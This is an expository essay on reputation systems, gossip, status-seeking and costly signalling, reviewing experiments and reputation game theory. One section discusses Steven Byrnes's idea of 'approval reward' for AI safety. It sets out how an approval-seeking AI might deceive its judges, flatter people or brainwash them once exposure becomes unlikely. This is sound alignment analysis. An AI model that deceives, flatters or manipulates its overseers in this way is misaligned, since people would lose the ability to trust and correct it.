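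Milinski also cites studies in which pictures of eyes made people more generous. In one, people paid more into a cafeteria's honesty box when it carried a photograph of eyes than when it carried a picture of a flower. Later researchers have disputed how reliable this effect is. Even if it is real, it is weak evidence about reputation systems, because no one could learn from a photograph who had failed to pay, whereas people in the experiment with two names had an actual reputation to lose.

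### Who helps off the record?

*Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game* (Engelmann and Fischbacher, 2009) reports the most informative experiment on motives. Eighty students in Zurich played 80 rounds of a donation game, in five sessions of 16 people. A donor who helped gave up 6 points, and the recipient gained 15. Each player's score showed how often they had helped in their last five turns as donor. Half of the players had a public score, which donors could see, and the other half had a private one. The two halves swapped after 40 rounds.

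In Engelmann and Fischbacher's game, players with a private score can learn other players' reputations but can't build one of their own. For them r, the value of a good name to the donor, is therefore zero, and they should help only if w, the weight they put on the recipient's payoff, is above 6/15, or 0.4.

When the recipient had a public score, donors with public scores helped 74% of the time and donors with private scores 37%. When the recipient's score was private, the figures were 69% and 32%. Having a public score roughly doubled how often donors helped. The help given by donors with private scores suggests that quite a few people care about strangers, although Engelmann and Fischbacher allow that some may have wanted to look good to the experimenters. These donors also helped people with good records more often, even though they had nothing to gain by it. This removes the doubt about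 motives that Wedekind and Milinski's results had left.

Because everyone played under both conditions, Engelmann and Fischbacher could compare each person's conduct on and off the record:

- 16 of the 80 did not help more when their score was public.
- 43 helped at least twice as often when it was public.
- 20 of those 43 never helped while their score was private, but did so several times while it was public.

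Those 20 people made up a quarter of an ordinary student sample. In this game, they cooperated only when they could gain from it, which the first section called a psychopathic strategy. Their choices are not evidence about their clinical traits, and they may well be kind to their friends. The experimenters could identify them only because they had the private scores.

The other players saw only public scores. Players with a public score of 4 out of 5 earned the most, averaging 2.42 points per round, against 1.92 for a perfect 5 and 1.39 for a 3. The most common public score was also 4, and players tended to help more when their public score was below 4 and less when it was above. The most common private score was 0. This is a case of pooling, because a public score of 4 could belong to a kind person who sometimes refused to help a cheat or to someone who had worked out which score earned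 the most. A perfect score may be slightly better evidence of kindness, since it earned about half a point less per round, but the player may not have worked out that a 4 earned more.

Selfish calculation also paid well. Players who at least doubled their helping when it was public, and mostly ignored others' records, earned 1.23 times the average for their session. Those who helped little or no more when it was public, but rewarded good records, earned 0.69 times the average. Engelmann and Fischbacher conclude that if players imitated those who earned the most, the calculating players would take over and cooperation would eventually break down. They suggest that observers could prevent this if they had enough information to use the standing rule.

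### Gossip

In these games a computer kept an accurate record. In *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity*, Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues (2007) had players in 14 groups of nine describe each other instead. According to a press account quoted in Bownds's *facts are no match for gossip* (2007), donors saw what their partner had done before and sometimes a comment from another player. Donors were more likely to give after a compliment such as "generous player!" and less likely after an insult such as "nasty miser".

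Most players passed on accurate gossip, so it could substitute for direct observation. In the models' terms, gossip raises q, the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record. But if comments can sway people who already have the facts, false comments can mislead them. Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski (2008), in *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness*, write that gossip has "a strong manipulative potential".

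*Gossip Versus Punishment* (Wu, Balliet and Van Lange, 2016) tested whether the threat of gossip changes behaviour, and compared it with the threat of a fine. In the study, 265 people recruited online played four rounds of a public goods game. Some could send notes about members of their group to those members' future partners, some could fine each other by giving up 1 point to take away 3, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

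People contributed an average of 7.44 points per round when gossip was possible and 6.38 when it was not, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). They averaged 7.22 with fines and 6.60 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wu and colleagues also compared gossip alone and fines alone with the group that had neither, and found standardised effects of 0.38 for gossip and 0.17 for fines. They conclude that gossip may promote cooperation better than punishment does. The contributions don't establish this, because the gap of 1.07 points for gossip is only 0.44 larger than the 0.63 for fines, and each gap has a standard error of about 0.5.

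Earnings differed much more clearly. Over the four rounds, people earned more with gossip (64.3 points) than without it (55.9), but less with fines (55.2) than without them (65.0). Part of this follows from the design, since notes were free and each fine took a combined 4 points from the two people involved. When fines were available, adding gossip restored most of the lost earnings.

People who had been able to gossip also behaved better afterwards, in a trust game where one player sends points to another, who decides how much to return. Although gossip was no longer possible, people from the gossip groups sent an average of 7.9 points, compared with 6.4 for the others, and returned 40% rather than 32%. This fits the earlier finding, from a simulated online market, that a reputation system can reinforce people's general trustworthiness. The trust game had only two rounds, though, so nobody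 knows how long the effect would last.

Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma (2022), in *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, object that earlier researchers often compared gossip with having no reputations at all, so the benefit may have come from having any record rather than from gossip itself. The same objection applies to Wu and colleagues' experiment, in which the people who couldn't gossip had no other way to pass on a reputation. Earlier researchers also concentrated on gossip meant to help the listener. When Testori and colleagues looked at other motives as well, they found that gossip mostly reduced cooperation.

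### A sign-up sheet by the mailboxes

Yoeli, Rand and colleagues (2013) tested whether people contribute more to a real public good when their neighbours can see who contributes (*Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment*). A Californian electricity company wanted permission to turn down people's air conditioners remotely when high demand threatened to cause a blackout. The researchers wrote to residents of 15 homeowners' associations and posted sign-up sheets in shared areas, usually by the mailboxes. Some sheets asked for a name and unit number, while others asked only for a code that neighbours couldn't connect with anyone. The table shows the share of residents who signed up.

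| Residents | Code only | Name visible |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,408 in the main experiment | 3.0% | 8.8% |
| In apartment buildings | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| In row houses and individual homes | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Owners | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| Renters | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| A further 1,005, whose letters did not mention the public good | 6.1% | 8.6% |

Making sign-ups visible nearly tripled participation, though more than nine in ten residents still didn't sign up. The increases among renters, people in houses and the further 1,005 residents were not statistically significant. Yoeli and colleagues took this pattern as a sign that reputation influenced sign-ups, because owners stay longer than renters and people in apartment buildings meet their neighbours more often. This interpretation seems reasonable, although owners and renters differ in many other ways.

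The comparison in the last row is less convincing. If people sign up to be seen contributing to a public good, calling the programme a public good should raise sign-ups when names are visible. But the sign-up rates with visible names were almost the same, at 8.8% and 8.6%. Most of the contrast came from the sheets with codes, where fewer people signed up if their letter had appealed to the public good. The test of the contrast was also inconclusive (p = 0.098).

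The company had previously offered people $25 to join. According to the original abstract, visibility had over four times the effect of the payment, while a 2014 reprint gives nearly seven times. In the reprint, the payment raised participation by an estimated 0.9 percentage points. That is so close to zero that a small change in the estimate changes the ratio a lot, so neither multiple is very informative.

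The experiment shows an effect on incentives, but people can care about their reputation without getting anything in return. Yoeli and colleagues did not measure whether neighbours later treated the volunteers any better, which *Helping in humans and other animals* considers the crucial part of indirect reciprocity.

If everyone who would sign with a code would also sign by name, then of every 88 people on the visible sheets, about 30 would have joined anyway and 58 joined because others could see. A neighbour who reads a name there should therefore think it about twice as likely that the person joined because the sheet was visible as that they would have joined anyway.

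Making behaviour visible also improves it only when the audience cares how people behave. Yoeli and colleagues mention an experiment in which American students contributed a great deal to a public good once their contributions were visible to people they would play against in pairs. Visibility had no such effect on students in Romania, who did not punish bad behaviour.

### One postcard dealer, eight names

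Good sellers on eBay may get higher prices because of their ratings or because they take better photographs and answer questions faster. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, list fifteen earlier studies, nearly all of which had to rely on statistical controls to separate these explanations. They instead had one dealer, co-author John Swanson, sell under several names. Swanson sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a net feedback score above 2,000. He put together 200 pairs of similar lots and randomly chose which lot in each pair to sell under his established name and which to sell under one of seven new accounts. Buyers got the same service from every account.

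After dropping two pairs with mismatched starting prices, the researchers found that 63% of the lots sold under the established name and 56% under the new ones. They estimate that buyers were willing to pay the established seller 8.1% more. The estimate is not very precise (95% confidence interval from about −1% to 19%) and is significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.044). Part of the premium may also reflect buyers' personal experience with Swanson rather than the ratings, since 17% of the people who bid on the established account's lots had already left feedback for that account, compared with 11% of those who bid on the new accounts' lots.

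The experiment shows how a seller's record affects whom buyers choose and what they pay. It can't show whether ratings made Swanson more honest, because the researchers deliberately kept his conduct the same. At the median price of $14.99, the premium was worth about $1.23 per lot. A seller who took the money and kept the cards to sell again would gain up to $15, so cheating would lose him money only if he lost the premium on more than about twelve later sales. That is not many for a dealer who lists dozens of items a week. But Swanson's established account already had one negative rating and still earned the premium, so a single complaint might not cost a seller much.

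In a smaller experiment, the researchers bought from three of the new accounts and left one or two complaints on each that the goods were not as described. Swanson then offered 35 more pairs of lots, listing one lot in each pair from an account with complaints and the other from an account without. The accounts without complaints sold 16 lots and those with complaints sold 14, and the researchers found no significant difference in what buyers would pay. The sample was small, and two of the complaints appeared within a minute of each other, which may have looked suspicious. Resnick and colleagues think it most likely that buyers never saw the complaints. Listings showed only a net score, and buyers had to click through to find negative comments. Another study found that the percentage of negative ratings began to affect prices only after eBay started displaying it in 2003.

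Buyers who ignored the complaints missed useful information, because an early complaint helped predict which sellers would disappoint the next buyer. In eBay sales from a single day in 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no earlier blemish received a neutral or negative rating 0.71% of the time, compared with 2.5% for sellers in the same range with exactly one blemish. But buyers could not tell from a complaint whether the seller was dishonest or just bad at packing parcels.

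## When does the pursuit of status produce good conduct?

A good record brings status in a group as well as buyers and gifts. The desire for status can lead people to donate blood or to bully others, depending on what the group's members reward and how much of each other's behavior they can see.

### Prestige and dominance

*The Evolution of Prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) distinguishes two ways of gaining rank in a group. Dominance, which is common among other primates, is rank won by force or threats, so others defer out of fear. Prestige is deference that people freely give to someone whose skill or knowledge they value. Henrich and Gil-White argue that prestige arose because humans learn by copying. A novice must spend time near the best hunter to learn from him, and offers praise or help in exchange. Newcomers can then work out whom to copy by seeing whom others defer to. A prestigious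 hunter who beats his admirers will lose them, while a dominant one keeps his followers for as long as they can neither leave nor fight back.

Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013), in *Two Ways to the Top*, tested whether people can gain influence both by intimidating others and by earning respect for their ability. They put 191 students who didn't know each other into small groups and asked them to imagine they had crashed on the moon. Each student privately ranked 15 pieces of equipment by importance for survival, and the group then agreed on a joint ranking. The researchers measured a member's influence partly by how close the joint ranking came to that member's private one. Members whom others found intimidating had more influence, as did those whom others respected for their ability. The groups liked the respected members but not the intimidating ones.

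These groups met only briefly, and nobody could leave for a better one, which probably helped the intimidating members. Still, a reputation system that ranks people by how often they get their way would give similar scores to a bully and an expert. Prestige doesn't guarantee kindness either, because people may admire a hunter only for his aim.

### What a generous act can prove

Where a group admires generosity, people can earn prestige by giving. Costly signalling theory, which the biologist Amotz Zahavi began in 1975 with an argument about animal displays, addresses whether a gift reveals anything about the giver's motives. According to the theory, a signal is believable if those who lack the quality it signals would lose more than they gained by faking it.

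Suppose a gift of size s costs the donor s and brings the recipient 3s. A kind person puts a weight of 0.2 on the recipient's payoff, so they gain 0.6s in satisfaction and the net cost is 0.4s. A selfish person bears the whole cost. Neither gives in private. Now suppose that being thought kind is worth 2 to each of them. The selfish person will make any gift smaller than 2, so a gift of 1 doesn't distinguish them from the kind person, who will give up to 5 because 0.4 × 5 = 2. A generous act identifies generous agents only if it costs others more than the status is worth to them, so in this example only gifts between 2 and 5 separate the two.

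Raising the value of status therefore makes small gifts less informative. If a good name is worth 4 instead of 2, only gifts from 4 to 10 separate the two people, and the kind person who used to give 3 now looks like everyone else. The signal fails completely if a swindler values a good name at 6, because he plans to exploit people's trust, while the kind person still values it at 2. He will match any gift up to 6 and she won't give more than 5, so no gift can distinguish them.

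How hard a gift is to give also depends on the giver's ability and wealth, as well as motives. *Turtle Hunting and Tombstone Opening* (Smith and Bliege Bird, 2000) describes men on the island of Mer in the Torres Strait who hunt turtles and provide the meat for public feasts, and interprets this as a costly signal of the hunters' abilities. Kindness alone wouldn't enable an unskilled hunter to provide the meat, and a rich donor can afford a large gift without being kind.

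### Status for contributors

Groups seem to reward giving with status. In *Nice Guys Finish First*, Hardy and Van Vugt (2006) had members of small groups choose between benefiting themselves and benefiting the group. People gave more when the others could see their contributions. The most generous members gained the highest status, and the others most often preferred them as partners. Status also rose with the cost of the contribution, as costly signalling theory predicts. People who want good partners therefore have to look more generous than their rivals, which Hardy and Van Vugt call "competitive altruism".

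In *Groups Reward Individual Sacrifice*, Willer (2009) found that high contributors gained status and influence, and that other members cooperated with them more and gave them more valuable gifts. The other members did so because they took the contributions as a sign that the person wanted to help the group. In Willer's last experiment, people who received status for their contributions went on to contribute more and thought better of the group. So status can reward public service while using few of the group's resources.

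However, Willer's participants may have been too trusting of the contributors they admired. Those contributors may have given only because others could see, like some of the residents who signed the visible sheets by the mailboxes.

In *Third-Party Punishment as a Costly Signal of Trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) checked whether such inferences are correct, using punishment instead of gifts. They wanted to explain why people will pay to punish someone who has treated a stranger badly. In their model, people differ in how much they gain from being trustworthy. Those who gain most also lose less overall by punishing, for instance because deterring selfish behaviour benefits them too. Punishing can therefore show that a person is trustworthy.

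In one set of experiments, people first had the chance to punish a selfish player at their own expense. A second participant then chose how much money to entrust to the first, who chose how much to return. Punishers were entrusted with more money than non-punishers and also returned more, so the extra trust was justified. When people could also help someone directly, they punished less, and punishment became a weaker sign of trustworthiness, while helping remained a strong one. An audience that can observe both should therefore give more weight to help than to condemnation when deciding whom to trust.

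### When looking good replaces doing good

Someone who wants to be admired has a reason to do good where others will see it. Suppose a volunteer has ten hours to spend at a shelter. An hour of serving meals does one unit of good, and an hour of repairing the boiler out of sight does three. A volunteer who cared only about the residents would repair the boiler and do 30 units of good. One who cared only about status would serve meals and do 10 units, yet the shelter's visitors would think better of that volunteer. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) analyzed the same problem for employers in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. When an employer pays for the tasks it can measure, workers put less effort into the rest, so a flat wage is sometimes better than a bonus.

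Status-seekers may prefer the more expensive way of doing good. Griskevicius, Tybur and Van den Bergh (2010), in *Going Green to Be Seen*, primed some participants to want status. This made them keener on environmentally friendly products, but only when they imagined shopping in public and the green product cost more than the ordinary one. A cheaper green product would do the environment just as much good. Priming findings have often failed to replicate, so this result deserves some caution.

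Rewards cause a different problem in Bénabou and Tirole's model. Suppose that 40 people in a town give blood without pay, and that 25 of them would stop if it didn't make them look public-spirited. The town then offers cash, which attracts 20 new donors. A third of the 60 donors now give for the money, so giving blood is weaker evidence of public spirit. If the 25 stop as a result, only 35 donors remain, fewer than before the town paid anyone.

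Ariely and colleagues found a milder version of this effect. They had people press keys to earn donations for a charity, sometimes with a payment for themselves as well. The payment increased effort less when others would learn how hard the person had worked. But payment rarely seems to backfire completely for blood donation. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2013), in *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations*, reviewed field studies and found that nearly all of the rewards offered had increased donations. That is probably good news for blood banks, which have less reason than lenders, for example, to care whether people's motives are pure.

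People can also seek status through moral talk, which demands less of them than giving blood. In *Moral Grandstanding*, the philosophers Tosi and Warmke (2016) define grandstanding as taking part in moral discussion to impress others with one's moral qualities. They argue that it pushes speakers to outdo each other, since someone who wants to look more outraged than the last speaker has to make a stronger claim. In *Moral Grandstanding in Public Discourse*, Grubbs, Warmke and colleagues (2019) surveyed people about these motives and found two kinds, the desire to inspire admiration and the desire to shame or silence opponents, which match the two routes to rank.

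*Signaling Virtuous Victimhood as Indicators of Dark Triad Personalities* (Ok, Qian and colleagues, 2020) reports the most direct link between moral display and self-interest. Its first studies showed that people were more willing to give resources to someone who came across as both a victim and a good person. In later studies, people who presented themselves this way more often scored higher on the "dark triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, even after the researchers controlled for demographic and economic characteristics associated with real victimisation. They were also more willing to lie for a bonus and to exaggerate how badly a colleague had treated them.

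These correlations are weak evidence about any particular person. Suppose one person in ten has strong dark traits and such people send the signal twice as often as everyone else. Then only 18% of the signals come from them (0.2 out of 1.1), and anyone who treats the signal as proof of bad character will be wrong more than four times out of five. Ok and colleagues accept that many people who send it have suffered real harm and behave decently. Statistical controls can't fully account for that harm, because two people of the same income and background may have had very different lives.

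The philosopher Neil Levy (2021) defends moral display more broadly in *Virtue Signalling Is Virtuous*. He argues that when many people publicly commit to a norm, others learn that it has support and have some reason to take it seriously, even if some of the speakers mainly want to look good. Audiences can also defend themselves against false signals by condemning hypocrites, but only if they discover the hypocrisy. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) found that people judged hypocrites more harshly than people who simply lied about behaving well. Hypocrites who admitted to doing what they condemned escaped this judgement, which suggests that people object mainly to the false signal.

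### Approval as a reward in the brain

The experiments don't explain why people want approval so much. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, proposes an answer in *Social drives 2* (2025). He treats the brain as a reinforcement learner, a system that learns to repeat whatever brings it reward. Evolution fixed what counts as reward, such as eating when hungry. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* similarly argues that the brain probably has many specific training signals built by evolution.

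Byrnes calls one of these signals "approval reward". A person feels pleasure when a friend or someone they admire feels good about them, and displeasure when that person feels bad about them. The effect is stronger the more important the other person seems, which is why, in his example, 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. Byrnes traces both the good and the bad sides of status-seeking to approval reward. The wish for credit makes people want to help those they admire, but it also makes them sugar-coat bad news and hide problems. In his view, approval reward leads people to seek prestige, while dominance comes from a separate drive to be feared.

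Byrnes rejects the idea that prestige is always the real goal. Someone who brings Zoe good news may enjoy her pleasure at hearing it, without calculating that she will admire them more later. Byrnes admits that the two explanations usually predict the same behaviour.

The pursuit of status is less likely to produce good conduct when nobody is watching. But Byrnes thinks that people get a faint version of the reward of approval just from imagining how they look to those they admire, perhaps thousands of times a day, and feel it as pride. A norm can then influence people even when they are sure that nobody will find out. He compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, where knowing that the spider can't get out doesn't immediately make the fear go away.

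Some experimental evidence fits this. In *Signaling When No One Is Watching*, Jordan and Rand (2020) found that people in anonymous games punished selfishness more when they had no chance to show their trustworthiness by sharing, which makes sense only if they were responding as though they had an audience. But Jordan and Rand think people were following a rule of thumb that reputation is usually at stake, which requires no special circuit in the brain.

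One reader of Byrnes's post objected that approval reward can't explain how punishment began. Punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take it as a sign of honesty, so somebody must have punished liars before that. Byrnes replied that people get angry with anyone who stands in their way, such as a sister who wants sushi when they want pizza. From many such cases, onlookers learn that anger at someone usually means dislike of what that person is doing. After that, someone can get angry with one person to show another, whom she admires, that she shares their values. This would also help to explain why people trusted the punishers in Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues' experiments.

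Byrnes's account is still a hypothesis. He places the circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but writes that, to his knowledge, scientists have not yet identified the groups of neurons that would mark others as friends or enemies. He suggests, just as tentatively, that sociopathy arises when low physiological arousal weakens approval reward but leaves drives such as hunger intact. Such a person would follow norms when that was useful and feel no pride in it, which comes close to a psychopathic strategy.

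Approval could also shape conduct without a dedicated circuit. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history, and that norms spread partly through them. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes disputes the standard theory that humans genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for norms, and proposes that culture supplies much of what the theory attributes to genes. Her criticism may not apply directly to Byrnes's circuit, which responds to other people's feelings rather than to rules. But if people mostly learn to care about norms, an engineer who copied only the innate part would leave out much of what makes people behave well.

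### Would a machine that wanted approval be considerate?

Byrnes wants to understand human motives because he thinks something like them might make a future AI safer. He has in mind a "brain-like" AI that would learn as the brain does and, without a suitable reward, would lie and cheat with complete indifference to people. The idea of building AI around approval is older, and Paul Christiano developed it in the 2010s. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* presents this idea alongside the worry that machines with their own objectives could come to shape the future. Arbital's related page *Act based agents* argues that AI built around approval would be robust to some errors, because even an AI with only a vague understanding of people could guess that its user would not approve of being killed.

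If the AI tries to get as much approval as possible, it gains by deceiving the judge. If it instead checks each plan against the judge's current standards, a plan to deceive or brainwash the judge scores badly before the AI carries it out. Byrnes gives a human example in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could impress Hugh by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of it, and the plan becomes unattractive.

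The disagreement about whether this would work in a machine can be put in one inequality. Let g be the approval that an agent gains by a deception, p the chance of exposure, L the approval it loses if exposed, and h the discomfort of imagining the judge's reaction. The agent stays honest if

pL + h > g.

With g = 1 and L = 10, a 20% chance of exposure is enough to keep the agent honest even if h is zero. At 1%, the expected loss from exposure is only 0.1, so h must be above 0.9. An AI far more capable than its judges might bring p close to zero, and its honesty would then depend almost entirely on h.

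In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes argues both sides in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist thinks h is mostly a leftover from p. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. An AI that could not plausibly get caught would lack this deterrent. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it and then alter their brains so they could adore it more.

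The optimist answers that people can care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, whom they cannot manipulate. Byrnes also notices that he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind it, yet is hardly bothered by annoying someone in public when he is confident he is right. He concludes that he takes pride in honesty itself. He is relying on introspection, and warns that his experience may not be typical.

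The pessimist then asks whether pride would last without occasional reminders from real people, since people with unchecked power often start behaving badly. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who in Byrnes's opinion stayed sane and humble through 30 years in power in Singapore. Lee's critics would dispute the example, and his power was never absolute.

A reader of the post about Alex and Hugh raised a related problem, which is that nothing corrects the approval an agent imagines if it drifts away from what is good. For example, Alex might gradually come to imagine a Hugh who tolerates white lies. Only the real Hugh could correct him, but if Alex keeps adjusting to the real Hugh's reactions, he can also learn which lies please Hugh. Byrnes describes a general form of this dilemma. An AI that keeps learning from its judges' verdicts will eventually find situations in which the verdicts no longer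 match what the judges meant, but if it stops learning from them, its old lessons will lose their meaning as the world changes. He calls both options intuitively unacceptable, though he leans towards continued learning.

Byrnes also doubts that the AI would learn the right lesson from approval. Hugh may approve of its answers for many reasons, and the only thing those answers are sure to share is that Hugh expressed approval of them. The AI would therefore learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest. Byrnes argues that an AI that wants immediate approval would flatter people, and one that wants their eventual approval would have a reason to brainwash them.

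Byrnes prefers to begin with something the AI would enjoy for its own sake. A man may become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends admire connoisseurs, or because he loves wine and comes to admire others who love it. Byrnes suggests that an AI that disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things might follow the second path and come to take pride in being honest and clear with people. Any capable agent has practical reasons to avoid being confused, so the hard part is getting from a dislike of confusion to honesty with others. Byrnes has only a partial account of how this happens in people and calls some of the details hazy.

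*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives need not resemble human ones, provided that they lead to safe behaviour whenever the AI actually gets an opportunity to go rogue. By that standard, pride would be one possible way to produce safe behaviour, among others. The paper concedes that an AI with some long-term goals might still find a harmful way to pursue them that its scruples don't forbid.

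Byrnes would keep some desire for real people's approval in his design because he thinks it encourages respect for others, though it also encourages flattery. He doesn't know how to balance it against the other motives. He currently favours building an AI that tries to work out the truth about the dangers of advanced AI and tells people what it finds, even when they don't want to hear it. He expects this plan to fail too, but considers the alternatives worse.

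## Why can an agent that does not care about others keep a good name?

An agent that doesn't mind how it would look to a judge has h = 0 in the inequality pL + h > g, so it stays honest only while the expected loss from exposure, pL, is greater than the gain from the deception, g. The expected loss can easily be greater for a seller with many sales ahead, like Dellarocas's opportunist. In the early 1980s, economists began to work out how long such an agent will keep behaving well and what others can learn from watching it.

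### The last sale

Suppose a seller will make exactly 100 sales, each to a different buyer who can look up all the earlier ones. A buyer gains 1 if the goods arrive, loses 1 if they don't, and gets 0 by not buying, so buyers buy if they think delivery is more likely than not. The seller earns 2 by delivering, 3 by cheating, and 0 if there is no sale.

If everyone knows that the seller is selfish, no trade takes place. At sale 100 the seller has no later buyer to impress and would cheat, so the buyer stays away. The seller therefore has nothing to lose at sale 99 and would cheat there too, so that buyer also stays away. The same reasoning applies back to sale 1. The seller ends with 0, although 100 honest sales would have brought in 200.

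The economist Reinhard Selten described this unravelling in a game about a chain store that faces one possible competitor after another. The store could start a price war against the first few to scare off the rest, but the same backward reasoning implies that it never will. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out the strange implication that a competitor who has watched the store fight every previous one must still expect it not to fight. Wolitzky (2024), in the MIT course notes *Lecture 9*, asks what the 101st competitor should do after the store has fought the first 100, since the prediction has already failed 100 times.

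### One honest seller in ten

The reasoning works only if everyone is certain that the store is selfish and that everyone else is certain too. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a small chance that the store enjoys price wars. Milgrom and Roberts added a small chance that it follows a fixed rule. Either change is enough to make reputation matter again.

For the seller, suppose that one in ten is honest and always delivers. A selfish seller now has someone to imitate. Cheating would prove the seller selfish and end all trade, while delivering keeps buyers in doubt. How long the imitation lasts can be worked out from the end:

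- At the last sale a selfish seller cheats, so the buyer buys only if the chance that the seller is honest, p, is at least 1/2.
- With two sales left and p below 1/2, a selfish seller delivers just often enough for a delivery to raise p to 1/2, which gives some hope of a last sale. By Bayes' rule the overall chance of delivery is then 2p, so the buyer buys if p is at least 1/4.
- Each further sale halves the threshold again, so with n sales left the buyer needs p to be at least (1/2)ⁿ.

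When p is 10%, a selfish seller delivers on every one of the first 96 sales. On the 97th, the seller delivers 78% of the time, and after that buyers become hard to find. The seller can expect to earn 195 in total, compared with 3 for cheating the first buyer.

Neither kind of seller cheats during those 96 sales (this is called pooling), so the chance that the seller is honest is still 10% at the end. Buyers start to learn which kind they face only when selfish sellers start to cheat.

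In Kreps and Wilson's game with the same thresholds, even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store likes fighting keeps competitors away as long as more than ten are still to come. A trusting audience makes the imitation last longer. If buyers think 95% of sellers are honest, a selfish seller cheats only the last buyer.

As in the repeated donation game, the agent must also value the future enough. Here, delivery pays only if the chance of reaching the next sale is at least one third. Similarly, Milgrom and Roberts found that the value of a reputation rises with how often its owner can use it and how much weight the owner gives to later profits.

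Both 1982 papers are about a reputation for aggression. Milgrom and Roberts mention the "fighting ships" that shipping companies used to undercut new rivals in the early twentieth century. A selfish agent making the same calculation can end up delivering parcels or bullying its competitors, depending on which makes others respond the way it wants.

### Which doubt?

One objection is that the answer depends on which doubt the theorist adds. If buyers suspect that a few sellers always cheat, rather than that a few are honest, trade still collapses. Kreps and Wilson themselves suspected that a clever choice of doubt could produce almost any result.

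Levine and Fudenberg (1989) answered much of this question in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. They studied a patient agent who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and has seen all earlier play. The opponents may suspect many things about the agent, but they must see some chance that it always takes one particular action, the one it would most like to commit to. The agent then earns almost as much as if it could make that commitment.

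Wolitzky presents the proof as a count of how often good conduct can surprise observers. Whenever observers think good conduct is less than 50% likely and the agent behaves well anyway, their belief that the agent is committed to good conduct must at least double. A belief that starts at one in a thousand can double only nine times before it would pass 100%, so at most nine observers can be that sceptical. A patient agent can wait for observers to expect good conduct.

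Wolitzky adds that steady good conduct only has to persuade others that the agent will keep behaving well, even if it doesn't persuade them that the agent is committed to doing so.

The theorem needs some changes when one side has to move first, because a seller who never gets a customer can't show that they would have delivered the goods. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) also stresses that the result depends heavily on patience, since the agent must expect to play a very large number of further rounds.

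### Twenty good acts

Observers rarely see perfect pooling, because everyone slips now and then. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 5% chance that a new bookkeeper is uncaring. Caring bookkeepers behave well in 99% of the cases that the employer observes. Uncaring ones imitate them and manage 95%. After twenty good acts in a row, the chance that the bookkeeper is uncaring is

0.05 × 0.95²⁰ / (0.05 × 0.95²⁰ + 0.95 × 0.99²⁰) ≈ 2.3%.

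So twenty good acts only roughly halve the probability that the bookkeeper is uncaring. If uncaring bookkeepers behaved well just half the time, the same record would reduce that probability to about one in 16 million. The table shows how much the result depends on how well uncaring bookkeepers imitate caring ones.

| How often uncaring agents behave well | Suspicion after 20 good acts | Suspicion after 100 good acts |
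|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 16 million | practically zero |
| 80% | 0.07% | practically zero |
| 90% | 0.8% | 0.0004% |
| 95% | 2.3% | 0.09% |
| 99% | 5% | 5% |

Lapses provide most of the evidence for identifying a fairly good imitator. If uncaring bookkeepers act well 95% of the time, a bad act is five times as likely to come from one of them as from a caring bookkeeper, so it offsets the evidence from about 39 good acts. One lapse after twenty good acts raises the probability that a bookkeeper is uncaring from 2.3% to about 10%. An employer who fired every bookkeeper with that record would still be wrong about nine times out of ten, because most of them are caring people who made a mistake.

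The last column is reassuring only if uncaring agents behave well at the same rate whatever is at stake. A bookkeeper who decides when to steal will be scrupulous about petty cash. A hundred good acts with small sums are then very weak evidence of how the bookkeeper will behave when the company sells a building.

### Why imitated reputations wear out

The seller with 100 sales couldn't cheat once without being exposed. Real observers are less sure what happened, since a missing parcel may have been lost in the post. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that this kind of uncertainty eventually destroys a reputation built by imitating honest agents.

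In the basic model, a long-lived agent is either committed to one way of acting or "normal", which means it does whatever benefits it most. Each customer deals with the agent once and sees only noisy signals of how it has acted. Any signal can follow any action, but customers could identify a fixed pattern of conduct from enough signals. If the committed agent acts in a way that a normal agent wouldn't in a single encounter, then customers facing a normal agent will eventually learn that it is normal, with probability one.

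Suppose a restaurant's customers think that its kitchen is either always careful, and sends out a bad dish 5% of the time, or always careless, and sends one out 20% of the time. If they are 50% sure that the kitchen is careful, one bad dish lowers their confidence to 20%. If they are 99.9% sure, one bad dish lowers it only to 99.6%, because they put it down to bad luck. A cook who has earned that much trust can save some effort with almost no loss of trust. But if the cook keeps doing this, the bad dishes add up, and customers' confidence falls to 50% after an average of about 50 meals cooked carelessly.

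The proof is by contradiction. If customers never worked out that the agent was normal, the signals would have to look the same for both kinds of agent, so customers would expect both to behave well and would trust them fully. But a normal agent does better by slacking when its customers trust it fully and blame bad luck for any bad signal, so the customers' expectation would be wrong.

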